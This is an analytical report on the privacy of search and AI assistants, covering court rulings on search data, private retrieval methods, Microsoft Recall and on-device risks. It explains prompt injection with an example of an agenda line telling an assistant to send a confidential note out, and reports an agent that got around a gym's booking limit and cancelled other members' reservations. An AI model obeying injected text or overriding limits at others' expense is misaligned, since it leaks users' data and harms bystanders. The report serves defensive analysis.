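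Kurtz challenged his warrant, and in December 2025 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled against him without agreeing on the reason. Three of its seven justices held that search engine users have no right to privacy in their search terms, and a fourth said she would agree if she had to decide. The three reasoned that people can avoid creating these records by visiting a library or calling a restaurant, and that Google had warned them about disclosure in its terms. Donohue (2025), dissenting in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*, replied that Google handles 85% to 90% of American searches and is indispensable in modern life. Colorado's highest court had reached nearly the opposite result in 2023, treating access to search terms as a seizure under the Fourth Amendment and a search under the state's constitution. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google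 Search Terms?* (2025) notes that both courts relied on Google's terms of service, and calls the question close.

The Pennsylvania opinion applies to "unprotected" searches and says that people who want privacy can shield their browsing. It sets aside the use of a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's internet address from the sites she visits. Someone who takes steps to hide her searches might therefore have a stronger legal claim to privacy as well as better protection in practice.

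In June 2026 the US Supreme Court weakened the argument that people lose constitutional protection for data they share voluntarily. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a credit union robbery had asked Google which phones were nearby at the time. The Court held six to three that obtaining this location data is a search, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). It reached this conclusion even though the records covered only about two hours and Okello Chatrie had switched on the location feature himself. The majority said that people carry smartphones to use what is on them, so they do not give up constitutional protection by agreeing to an app's terms.

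In a passage quoted by Techdirt's *SCOTUS Hands Down Limited 4th Amendment Win In Geofence Warrant Case* (2026), the opinion likened location records to emails and documents, which a user reasonably regards as her own even on Google's servers. This comparison seems to fit a saved chat history, which people reopen and continue, better than a list of old queries, which few people look at. But the Court has not ruled on either. NC Criminal Law expects the decision to influence future cases about search terms. A speaker quoted by Abdalla and Ross warned that police could use the same technique to find people who typed particular prompts into AI systems.

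Even if search terms receive full protection, the police can still obtain them with a valid warrant. In *Okello T. Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court did not decide whether a warrant that covers everyone can ever be specific enough, and it returned the case to the appeals court. Google used an earlier ruling in the case to challenge more than 3,000 location warrants, and the police withdrew about half of them.

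Meanwhile, Google stopped storing users' location history on its servers and left it on their devices. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, noted that a similar warrant served on Google would now yield nothing. This is strong evidence for the fourth premise, since moving the records to users' devices ended this kind of search at Google without any help from the courts. The police can still seize a phone, but they first need some reason to pick that phone. Google could make this change because it did not need everyone's location history to provide maps, but it does need some form of the query to search its index.

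### ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

People who sue a company can also gain access to its users' conversations. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted to know how often ChatGPT used or reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that millions of users with no part in the dispute had deleted. The obligation lasted until late September.

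The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, which the two sides reduced to 20 million. OpenAI then objected to handing over whole conversations, most of which were unrelated to the case, but in November Wang ordered it to produce them with identifying details removed. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) says that OpenAI delivered the sample in December with so many redactions that the court reportedly called it unusable. The publishers say that OpenAI had already gathered about 78 million anonymised chats for its own research into copying. In July 2026 they asked the court to penalise the company for deleting logs and hiding its search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported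 that the court had not ruled on the main copyright claims by early November.

A promise to delete chats after 30 days therefore holds only while no court orders otherwise. Nobody can order a provider to preserve a conversation it never received. If the employee sues over her dismissal, her employer's lawyers may still request relevant chats from her laptop, but she will know and can contest the request.

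### Six ways to reveal less

Several methods let people search a remote index without sending the provider an ordinary query under their own name. They protect different things, and some work well together.

| Method | What the provider can still learn | Main cost | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaying the query | The full query, but not who sent it if many people share the relay | Search engines may block the relay | The relay's operator |
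| Masking names | Most of the words, and who sent them | Worse results | The software that does the masking |
| Sending only an embedding | The topic, the results and often much of the wording | No exact keyword matching; the index must use the same embedding model | The provider, not to reconstruct the text |
| Private information retrieval | That a search took place, and when | Heavy computing and traffic, weaker ranking | With two servers, their operators not to collude; with one, the cryptography |
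| Confidential computing | The size and timing of requests | Special servers and continual outside checking | The hardware's maker and those who inspect the software |
| Splitting the task | Whatever goes to the cloud | A powerful computer for the local part | The software that decides what is sensitive |

### Relaying a query and masking names

SearXNG, which forwards queries in the do-it-yourself setup from mid-2026, leaves out the user's cookies and account details, so each engine receives a request from the machine that runs SearXNG. If that machine is the employee's own laptop, the request still carries her home internet address, and an engine can link her queries much as before. Running SearXNG herself therefore gives her little anonymity, though it lets her control how results are merged.

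When many people share a SearXNG server, search engines receive each user's queries mixed with everyone else's, but the server's operator can read them all. Similarly, when ChatGPT sends a query to an outside search company without the user's name, OpenAI still knows who asked and what they asked. Search engines also tend to mistake a busy SearXNG server for an automated scraper and block it.

The user's device can encrypt a query so that only the search provider can read it, then send it through a relay run by another organisation. The relay sees the user's internet address but not the query, and the provider sees the query but not the address, so they would have to cooperate to connect the two. This protects the user better, but the provider has to support it, and the query itself may still identify the user. Thelma Arnold's searches would have been just as revealing if they had reached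 AOL through a relay, as long as something in them showed that they came from the same person.

To mask a query, software on the device replaces names, places and dates with blanks or general terms before sending it. In *As We May Search*, Zerhoudi and colleagues tested this on 285 privacy-sensitive queries from public collections of legal and clinical text. The masked queries still contained 86% of the original words and exposed 61% of the names and other sensitive details. Search quality, measured by how well the ranking placed relevant documents among the first ten, fell by 24%.

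The software missed many sensitive details, and removing the ones it found took away words that the search needed. Better language models can probably recognise more names, but they can't avoid removing words that the search needs. The employee would have the same problem if she left out her employer's name. A description can also identify somebody without naming anyone. For example, a question about a nurse with a rare disease in a town with one hospital might fit only one person.

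### Sending an embedding instead of words

The device can send only the query's embedding, a list of numbers, instead of its words. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested this on the same 285 queries, using lists of 384 numbers. The search kept 99.9% of the quality it had with the original text. They also reported that none of the 708 sensitive names and details in the queries could be reconstructed from the lists.

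The device sends no words because the method converts them all to numbers. Doing this on the laptop instead of the server makes little difference to the ranking, because a server that searches by meaning would convert the words into a similar list of numbers anyway. Some quality would be lost because the method handles queries that need an exact match, such as a statute number, badly.

The third result would be important for privacy if it held generally, but *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that texts can be rebuilt from their embeddings. The paper's program starts with a guess at the text and compares the guess's embedding with the one it is trying to decode. A trained model uses the difference to propose a better guess, and the program repeats the process. It exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly 25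 words each), and it recovered most patients' full names from a collection of clinical notes. Queries are usually shorter than these passages, so they are easier to recover.

Morris and colleagues could query the embedding model as often as they liked. A search provider can do this too, because its index has to use the same model as the user's device. Hiding the model from other attackers may not help much. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one without any matching pairs of texts to learn from. They could then extract information about the original texts, including corporate emails, from the translations. The method in Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) does not require training a separate decoder for each embedding model.

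Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that attacks of this kind can recover parts of a query, especially a short one with distinctive words. They think the risk with 384 numbers and a general-purpose model is much lower than with plain text, but they call its size an open problem. Their reconstruction result is evidence only about the queries and the test they used. A privacy guarantee would have to limit what any attacker could learn, even with methods not yet invented.

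The provider may not need to decode the embedding, because it has to know which documents are closest to the query in order to return them. If those documents are all about dismissal during illness, it knows what the employee is asking about. To find out where she works, it could compute embeddings for the same question with the name of each large company added and see which is closest to hers. The police could do something similar by computing the embedding of a phrase and asking the provider for everyone who had sent something close to it. Such a warrant might catch even more people than a keyword warrant, since it would also cover those who expressed the idea in different words.

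Embeddings prevent casual reading of a log, and small random changes to their numbers can make the original text harder to reconstruct, though they somewhat reduce search quality. Sending the embeddings through a relay would also hide the sender's address. The provider can still see which results it returned.

### Private information retrieval

Private information retrieval, which Chor, Goldreich and colleagues introduced in 1995, hides from the provider even which entry a user retrieves. Its simplest version uses two servers that hold identical copies of an index and do not share what they receive.

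Suppose the index has four items, each a string of four binary digits, and the user wants item 3, on sick leave. Her device flips a coin for each item to decide whether to include it in a request to server A. Say the coins pick items 1 and 4. The device then sends server B the same selection with only item 3 changed. Since item 3 was not in the first request, it goes into the second. (If the coins had picked item 3 for server A, the device would leave it out of the request to server B.)

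| Item | Content | In the request to A | In the request to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wages | 0101 | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Holidays | 0011 | No | No |
| 3. Sick leave | 1110 | No | Yes |
| 4. Pensions | 1000 | Yes | Yes |
| Combined reply | | 1101 | 0011 |

Each server combines the items in its request digit by digit. It writes 1 if an odd number of them have a 1 in that position, and 0 otherwise. Server A combines 0101 and 1000 into 1101. Server B combines the same two items and 1110 into 0011. The user's device then combines the two replies by the same rule. Items 1 and 4 cancel out because they are in both replies, which leaves 1110, item 3.

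Server A receives a selection made by coin flips, so each of the 16 possible selections is equally likely whichever item the user wants. The same is true of server B, because changing whether one fixed item is included in a random selection gives another random selection. Neither operator can learn anything about her choice from its own request, however powerful its computers are. But if the operators compare the two requests, they will see that only item 3 differs. The user therefore has to trust that the operators will not collude and will not both receive court orders from the same investigation.

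The method also takes a lot of computing. A server must be ready to use every item in the index for every request, because if it could safely skip an item, it would know the user did not want that item. In this simple version, the request also needs one bit per item, so an index of a billion items requires sending 125 megabytes to each server. Newer methods make the request much smaller, but the servers still have to work through the index or do much of the work in advance.

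A single server can return an item without learning which one it was by using homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The device sends an encrypted 1 for the item it wants and an encrypted 0 for each of the others. The server multiplies every item by its encrypted number and adds up the results. Every other item becomes zero, so the total is the chosen item, which only the user's device can decrypt. The user no longer has to trust two operators, but this method requires more computation.

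### Searching the web privately

A user can request a specific item only if she knows which one she wants, and a web search first has to find the relevant items. *Private Web Search with Tiptoe* (Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this privately for a large index. The system groups pages on similar subjects into clusters and gives the user's device a short description of each cluster. The device computes the query's embedding, picks the nearest cluster and sends the embedding encrypted, in a form that hides the choice of cluster from the server. The server calculates scores for how well the pages match, without seeing the query or the scores. The device decrypts the scores and uses private information retrieval to fetch the addresses of the best pages.

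Tiptoe used 45 servers to search 360 million web pages. Each search took 2.7 seconds and transferred 56.9 mebibytes of data, about as much as a minute and a half of high-definition video. The device could download about three quarters of that data before the user typed anything. Each search used 145 core-seconds of computing, or almost two and a half minutes on a single processor core.

In a standard test of search quality, Tiptoe put the best page in position 7.7 on average, compared with 6.7 for a classic keyword method and 2.3 for a modern search without privacy protection. Some of the difference arises because Tiptoe searches one cluster at a time, so it can't return a good page from another cluster. It did better with general ideas such as "knee pain" than with exact strings such as a street address, so it might find the employee a decent explanation of the law on sick leave but miss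 the page that names her employer.

The computing time Tiptoe needs for each query grows in proportion to the size of its index. Google says its index contains hundreds of billions of pages. With an index a thousand times larger than its own, Tiptoe's method would need about 40 core-hours per query, which no provider would spend on a free search.

Later systems reduce this overhead by working under different assumptions. *Scalable Private Search with Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues at Apple, 2024) describes a system in which each device adds some fake queries and sends all its queries through an anonymising network at random times. This hides which queries are real and who sent them, so the server can search only the part of the index that each query needs. Wally handled about 3,000 queries a second, around 60 times as many as the best earlier system. However, it needs many simultaneous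 users, and its guarantee allows a small, measurable leak, whereas Tiptoe's cryptography allows none.

*Pacmann* (Zhou, Shi and Fanti, 2025) gives more of the work to the user's device. The device moves through a map of related documents, privately fetching the next part of the map at each step. This reached about 90% of the ranking quality of an equivalent search without privacy. With up to 100 million items, it cut computing time by as much as 62% and delay by as much as 24% compared with earlier private systems. However, the device first has to go through the whole index and store some information about it. This would be difficult on a phone, and part of it has to be repeated when the index changes, which happens all the time with a web index.

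Apple already uses this technique with a smaller index. Since 2024, its Photos app has recognised landmarks by sending an encrypted embedding of part of a picture to a server, which compares the embedding with a database of places without being able to read it. An index of a country's statutes and official guidance would be much closer in size to Apple's database than to the whole web, and searching it privately could answer half of the employee's question.

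### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets the server work with readable text but tries to keep the server's operator from seeing it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute both use remote attestation, in which the server proves what software it is running before the device sends anything. The proof is useful only if somebody knows what that software does, so Apple publishes its server software in a public log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. An iPhone does not send requests to a server whose software is missing from the log.

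Apple's servers also lack two things that server operators normally rely on, general-purpose logging and a remote login that would let an engineer look around. The servers delete each request after answering it and discard the keys to their storage whenever they restart. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, so an attacker who took over one server could not easily steer a particular person's requests to it.

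If this works as intended, a warrant for old requests would produce nothing, as with location history. A government could try to make the company install software that records future requests. The company would then have to either publish that software in the log, where outside researchers might notice it, or break the checks that its customers' phones run. This is far better than a promise in a privacy policy, but it relies on researchers continuing to read a large amount of complicated code.

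The hardware is harder to secure, because the operator owns the machines and can open them. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the security company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They attached a device made from less than $1,000 of parts to the memory of servers with Intel and AMD chips and extracted secret keys, including some used for attestation. An attacker could use those keys to make an unprotected computer appear protected. The attack requires physical access and does not show that anyone has broken into Apple's or Google's service, but it means users have to trust the chip's designer and the data centre's guards and procedures.

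A protected server can run a large model at close to normal speed, so the user gives up little. For a search, the main question is how much of it happens inside that server. Apple's web lookups, for example, go through a separate service.

### Splitting a task by sensitivity

On 1 September 2026 Perplexity launched its hybrid compute feature for Macs with Apple chips. A large model in the cloud breaks a task into parts. It keeps the web research and difficult reasoning, and gives anything that involves private files to a smaller model on the Mac. Before the Mac sends anything to the cloud, a program called the Privacy Gate looks for names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. If it finds any, the user decides whether to share that part of the task or have it done on the Mac, according to *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026).

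In Perplexity's demonstration, a lawyer updated a brief using confidential case files on a Mac while a cloud model looked up public case law. Perplexity said that only anonymised legal questions left the Mac. Local work costs no credits, which the company charges for cloud use. Users can choose from three local models, and Perplexity recommends its modified version of an Alibaba Qwen model.

This is convenient because the user does not have to decide in advance where each part of her work should run. But the cloud model reads the original request to divide it up, so the whole request has to be safe to share. A program that looks for identifying details can't protect information that is sensitive because of its meaning. For example, the gate might well let through "Can they dismiss me before my operation in March?" because it contains no name, address or account number, even though it discloses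 an illness, a date and a dispute at work.

The anonymised questions have the same weaknesses as masking, since a well-informed reader may recognise a case from its facts. If the cloud model also combines the local and cloud results, it needs at least a summary of what the local model found, and that summary may be as sensitive as the files.

Perplexity trained the gate and decides what it looks for, so the user must trust the company's judgement as well as its software. Administrators at business customers can set one policy for the whole organisation and inspect a record of what left each device. Such a record would help anyone check Perplexity's claims. But if an employee uses a work laptop to ask about their manager, a colleague of that manager could read the record.

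### Opening a result

When the user or her assistant opens a search result, the website receives a request from her internet address and can record which page was opened. Her internet provider, or whoever runs the network in her office or hotel, can usually see the name of the site, though encryption hides the page itself. If her laptop opens a trade union's guide to dismissal and then a clinic's website, an observer may learn nearly as much from these records as from the query.

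An assistant may open all ten search results to find the best answer, while a person might click on only two. One of the ten could be her employer's page about sick leave, and the employer would then have a record of a visit from her address. EFF warns that a local model can leak data to third parties in this way whenever it uses web tools. The next query can reveal more than the first, because the assistant may include something it has just read in her files.

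The provider could supply stored copies of the pages, so that the websites would receive no requests from her, but the provider would then know which pages she read. Fetching the copies by private information retrieval would hide this too, but it would take far more resources than fetching a list of web addresses, because pages are long and the system has to make every item the same size. A VPN hides her IP address from the websites and the names of the sites from her local network, but its operator can see both. Tor, a free network, passes traffic through several volunteers' computers so that no single operator can see both, but it is slower and many websites block it.

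The employee's most practical choice today is probably to keep her files on the laptop, search the web with a general question that leaves out her employer's name, and send both the query and the page requests through a relay or VPN. If she needs pages about the employer, she can search for the name separately, later and over another connection. The search provider will still be able to read her queries, but it will have less reason to connect them with her illness.

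## Privacy and security risks of an assistant on the device

A relay or an encrypted query protects the user from the search provider. But a useful local assistant also reads her files, messages and calendar, and some of the people she most wants to keep these from can get into her laptop more easily than a provider can. So the fourth premise, that running a search on the device exposes less about the user, also depends on what happens on the device.

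### Six ways privacy can fail on a laptop

*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) argues that running a model locally determines only where the computing happens, not which files the assistant may combine, what it may remember or with whom it may share information. The paper draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on information reaching the right people for the right purposes, not only on keeping it secret.

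They describe six kinds of failure. Suppose the employee on sick leave asks the assistant on her laptop how much notice her contract requires.

1. Access expansion means that the assistant uses sources the task does not call for. She asked about her contract, but the assistant has permission to search everything, so it also opens her calendar and personal email.
2. Context collapse means that information from one part of her life influences another. The assistant considers her clinic appointments together with her manager's messages.
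3. Inference amplification means that it works out a sensitive fact that no source states. From a weekly appointment, the clinic's address and a pharmacy receipt, it concludes that she has cancer.
4. Persistence means that it keeps information after the task is over. It saves the conclusion in its memory, in case this helps with later requests.
5. Actionable disclosure means that it acts on information it should have left out. Three weeks later she asks for a draft reply to her manager, who wants to know when she will be back. The draft mentions that her chemotherapy ends in May, and she sends it without reading it closely.
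6. Governance drift means that the rules change after she has agreed to them. An update might let the assistant read her text messages, or send difficult requests to a server along with whatever it has remembered.

No data leaves the laptop until she sends the email. The provider never learns about her illness, but her employer does.

Deleting the pharmacy receipt could leave its embedding, a summary of it and the conclusion about cancer in place. Chung and Badhe treat each of these as private data and propose a deletion test that checks every place where a copy might remain.

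### An audit of four products

Chung and Badhe also scored four products on how well their makers document protections against such failures. Apple's Foundation Models framework lets apps use the language model on an Apple device, and AICore does the same for Google's Gemini Nano model on Android phones. The other two are Private Cloud Compute, Apple's confidential-computing service, and Microsoft's Recall, which lets people search past screenshots.

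Each product received a score from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. A 0 requires evidence that a protection is missing. A general policy or broad setting gets a 1, and a protection designed for the specific feature gets a 2. A 3 requires evidence that the company enforces the protection and has tested it, including after updates. If the documents don't settle an important point, the result is "undetermined".

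| Dimension | What it covers | Foundation Models | Private Cloud Compute | AICore | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation and context access | Whether the feature uses only the data a task needs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contextual boundary and inference restraint | Whether it keeps separate parts of a person's life apart and avoids needless sensitive conclusions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory and retention | What it keeps, for how long, and whether deletion works | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
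| Tool and fallback mediation | Whether it controls, and tells the user about, actions in other programs and transfers to other servers | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Accountability, user agency and change | Whether somebody is responsible, users can object and someone reviews changes | Undetermined | 1 | Undetermined | 1 |

The first two rows matter most for the employee. All four products limit which apps, accounts or servers can see data, but none has a documented rule that would stop an assistant from using a clinic appointment to answer a question about a contract.

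Apple's cloud service, Private Cloud Compute, scored at least as well as its local model on every dimension, but this does not mean it is more private. Apple has published detailed information about how the service works, while the app using the local model decides much of what happens to the data around it. Equal scores can also reflect different practices. Private Cloud Compute and Recall both scored 2 for memory, although Apple specifies that its servers do not keep requests, while Microsoft specifies what Recall keeps and for how long.

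Both authors work at Google, which makes one of the four products and competes with the makers of the others. They scored public documents and did not run any of the systems, so the scores reflect what the companies have explained and don't measure how often private data leaks. To check the method, one author and a Google colleague scored the products separately and agreed on 19 of 20 items. However, 12 of the 20 items belonged to dimensions on which all four products scored the same, which makes the agreement weaker support for the method. Their one disagreement was about Google's AICore, and the final table uses the less favourable result.

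Chung and Badhe outline a test on a real device, which would be more informative. The tester puts a fact about medical leave in a personal email, forbids the assistant to use that email, and asks it to prepare for a work meeting. If the fact influences the output, even in a paraphrase, the assistant has failed. If the fact never appears in a dozen runs, the result is inconclusive unless the tester knows which sources the assistant could reach and has repeated the test after updates.

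### Microsoft Recall and other people with access

Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the user search it in ordinary language. This happens on the PC, and Microsoft does not receive the screenshots. The feature's history is therefore a good test of how private local data is.

*Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows' incoming Recall AI feature* (Meyer, 2024) reports that when Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, it planned to save snapshots by default. British and Irish regulators asked for more information. Microsoft answered critics by saying that an attacker would need to get hold of the computer, unlock it and sign in. "I've got some news for Microsoft about how domestic abuse works," wrote the security expert Eva Galperin. For some people, the attacker lives in the same home and already knows the password.

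Microsoft was also wrong to say that an attacker needed physical access to the computer. The researcher Kevin Beaumont tried ordinary data-stealing malware on a PC with Recall. By his account, quoted in Willison (2024), Microsoft's security software detected the malware but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then the Recall data had been stolen.

In June 2024, Microsoft switched Recall off by default and then limited it to volunteer testers, according to its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described a more thorough redesign that September. Recall now encrypts the snapshots, ties the keys to the user's sign-in and processes the data in an isolated part of memory. Owners of Copilot+ PCs received this version in April 2025, and how well it protects them depends on the attacker.

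The Register's *Tested* (2025) found that anyone with the user's PIN could see everything Microsoft's Recall had saved. The reporter connected from a second computer and entered the PIN when Recall prompted for a face scan. Microsoft allows the PIN as a fallback in case the camera or fingerprint reader breaks. Peter Snyder of Brave, whose browser blocks Recall, warned that an abusive partner could see a victim's visits to websites offering help or a way to escape.

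Recall's filter for passwords, card numbers and identity numbers worked in many of The Register's tests but missed a card number on a page without words such as "checkout". The filter would not catch the employee's reading about her illness, which contains no such number. She could use a private browsing window, which Recall does not record in the main browsers, or exclude particular websites. However, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, parts of an excluded site can still appear in snapshots, for example in the browser's history.

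Windows removes Recall by default from computers that an employer manages. An administrator can make it available, but Microsoft says they cannot start saving snapshots for an employee or look at them. Other software on a work laptop may give the employer more access. Chung and Badhe note that workers on managed devices may face screen capture and administrators' logs, even when the AI runs locally. An employee who wants to ask an assistant about her dismissal would do better to use her own computer.

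A repairer's access depends mostly on whether the laptop is locked and whether the owner has shared the PIN. Encryption protects a locked laptop fairly well, but a repairer with the PIN has the same access as a partner who knows it. Backups also need protection because they may contain the assistant's memory.

**Malware.** GeekWire (2026) reported in April that researcher Alexander Hagenah had shown that a malicious program could copy snapshots from Microsoft's Recall without administrator rights. His tool does not break the encryption, and it works only after the user has signed in to Recall. According to TechSpot, Microsoft replied that this was not a new vulnerability. In 2024, however, the company had said its design would restrict malware that tried to "ride along" with a sign-in.

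Microsoft's reply is reasonable in that malware running under someone's account can usually read much of what that person can. But Recall gives the malware much more to read. Unless someone sets a time limit, Recall deletes old snapshots only when they fill their allotted space, which is 75 GB on a computer with 512 GB of storage. Malware that might otherwise find the employee's contract and whatever is on her screen that day could also find pages she read months ago and never saved.

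Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall in April 2026, so its direct effect is small, but the idea is spreading. Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity* describes a similar option from OpenAI called Computer History. Microsoft is also testing a more modest alternative, Context Vault, which takes no automatic screenshots and contains only what users add by hand, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*. This makes it a less complete record of a user's activity but reduces what a thief could find.

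### Prompt injection

Some attackers need no access to the device, because the assistant will read what they write. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an assistant wrongly obeys as an instruction. In an example from Chung and Badhe, a meeting agenda contains a line telling the assistant to send a confidential note to an outside address. The assistant should treat this line as part of the agenda. But a language model receives the user's request and the agenda as one long sequence of text, and it can mistake one for the other. (Pages written to win a higher place in answers use a related weakness, but they try to change what the assistant recommends, while prompt injection can change what it does.)

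An assistant can leak private data this way if it can access the data, is exposed to text from strangers and can send information out. The employee's hybrid search meets all three conditions, because it reads her contract, reads web pages and sends queries and page requests, even if it cannot send email. Moving the model from a server to her laptop changes none of this. Confidential computing doesn't help either, because it hides data from the server's operator but doesn't affect which instructions the model follows.

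Removing any one of the three prevents the leak. A local search with no network connection might still find an email containing a malicious instruction and give a wrong answer as a result, but it could not send her contract to anyone. A web assistant without access to her files could send out only what she had told it.

Most people want an assistant that can do more than that. Chung and Badhe propose that software outside the model compare each action with what the user asked for, so that text from a web page can never add a recipient to an email. An assistant can also ask for confirmation before it sends anything. This works only if the user reads what she is confirming, and the employee did not read the draft to her manager.

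### Incidents with personal agents

OpenClaw, a personal assistant with broad access to its users' computers, became popular in early 2026. It often relies on a model in the cloud, so it is not always strictly local. But many of its risks come from what it can reach on the user's machine, and a local model would not remove them.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that 19% of test attacks succeeded against OpenClaw. The rate for five similar agents ranged from 16% to 55%. The tests included malicious messages, web pages and attachments. Because researchers chose the attacks, these rates do not measure how likely an ordinary user is to suffer one. However, the large differences between similar products suggest that developers can make such agents much safer.

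Add-ons are another weak point. OpenClaw learns new tasks from "skills", which combine a small program with written instructions for the agent. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), anyone can upload a skill to a public library called ClawHub, and an agent can add skills to itself. The second most downloaded skill helps agents find other skills. An agent can therefore install a stranger's program that the agent's owner has never heard of.

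Fadilpašić's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026) reported in June that two of the harmful skills contained data-stealing malware for Macs. Others may leak data through carelessness. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a report by the security company Snyk on more than 280 skills that exposed access keys and personal information.

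The problem extends beyond OpenClaw. In December, The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) described add-ons that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. They launched malware on Windows computers before the AI had used the add-on, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped them.

An agent can also harm other people while serving its user, even when nobody is attacking it. The security company Aikido tested Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw on a gym's booking system with a seven-day limit. The agent got around the limit in 9 of 10 runs, and in two of them it cancelled another member's booking, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026).

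The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 flaws, rating two as high severity and none as critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). In some cases, a limit on what the agent could do did not carry over properly from one step of a task to the next. By September, the developers had fixed everything they could act on, but the fixes protect only people who install the new version.

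### Provider or laptop

Updates are one of the provider's main advantages. When its security staff fix a flaw on its servers, every user benefits without doing anything. The employee running a local assistant has to update her operating system, the program that runs the model and each add-on, and she may not notice when a developer stops maintaining one of them. Providers can also pay outsiders to look for flaws. *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026) describes how Hacktron AI took over OpenAI employees' accounts and reached an internal code repository. OpenAI learned of the problem from people it could reward, but few laptop owners will ever receive such a warning.

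The same case shows that a leading AI company can have serious weaknesses, and a provider has far more to lose than one user does. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (November 2026) reported that attackers had stolen users' prompts from three companies that host AI models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to such companies, dropped all three and stopped listing 125 model endpoints as eligible for "zero data retention". Anyone who runs an open-weight model through a hosting company depends on that company's security, even if she chose the model herself.

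Someone who breaks into a single laptop gets one person's data. This limits the harm to society more than the harm to that person, whose laptop may contain more about them than any provider has. But attackers can reach many laptops at once through a popular add-on.

| Threat | Fully remote search | Confidential computing | Hybrid search | Fully local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone breaks into the provider | Can expose questions, uploaded files and history | Mostly removed, if the design holds | Can expose queries, but not local files | Removed |
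| A partner uses the unlocked device | Can read any history the account shows | Can read any history the device shows | Can search local files and the assistant's memory | Can search local files and the assistant's memory |
| Malware runs on the device | Can steal files and possibly account access | Can steal files and anything the app displays | Can also steal the assistant's index and memory | Can also steal the assistant's index and memory |
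| A web page contains a malicious instruction | Can leak what the assistant can access | Can leak what the assistant can access | Can leak local files if the assistant reads them | Cannot leak data without a connection, but a saved page can distort answers |
| The user neglects updates | Affects the device, but not the provider's servers | Affects the device, but not the provider's servers | Affects the device and the assistant | Affects the device and the assistant |

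The fourth premise therefore holds for the provider and anyone who hacks it or serves it with a warrant, but it can be false for a partner or a thief, because a local assistant may gather scattered information into one searchable place. EFF considers local models generally the most private option, but warns that agents often request complete access to a device, including otherwise secure apps such as encrypted messengers.

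The employee can avoid much of the extra risk by limiting what the assistant can access and do. To answer her question, it needs the folder with her contract and her manager's emails, but not her calendar or pharmacy receipts. She can turn off its long-term memory, block it from sending email and choose a PIN that nobody else in the house knows. The assistant will then be less help with other tasks, and she will have to write to her manager herself.

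## How well local assistants find and answer

The fifth premise is that a search run on the user's device can be good enough. When the employee on sick leave asks how much notice her contract requires, the assistant has to be working, find the clause and answer correctly from it. A system can do well at one of these and badly at another.

### Finding the right document

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested retrieval on a laptop with Apple's 2020 M1 chip and 16 GB of memory. They used MS MARCO, a public set of search questions and short passages in which people have marked the passages that contain an answer. They built eight collections from it, ranging from 1,000 to 1 million passages, and ran 200 questions on each. Each collection contained all the passages marked as answering its questions, plus other passages chosen at random.

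They scored each ranking with a standard measure called nDCG@10, which covers the first ten results. A correct passage earns 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and so on, down to 0.29 in tenth, the same weights as in the earlier example of the law firm's page. The score is the total divided by the highest total any order could have earned.

Suppose two passages on the employee's laptop answer her question, and the assistant ranks them first and third. That ranking gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points. The best ranking, first and second, would get 1.63 points, so the score is 1.5/1.63, or 0.92. If only one passage answers her question and the assistant ranks it second, the score is 0.63.

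| Passages | Score with embeddings | Score with keywords (BM25) | Score with both | Time to prepare embeddings | Time to prepare keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 2.4 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.969 | 0.711 | 0.903 | 23 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.910 | 0.592 | 0.849 | 3.2 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 500,000 | 0.789 | 0.448 | 0.734 | 32 minutes | 10 seconds |
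| 1,000,000 | 0.736 | 0.409 | 0.680 | 48 minutes | 19 seconds |

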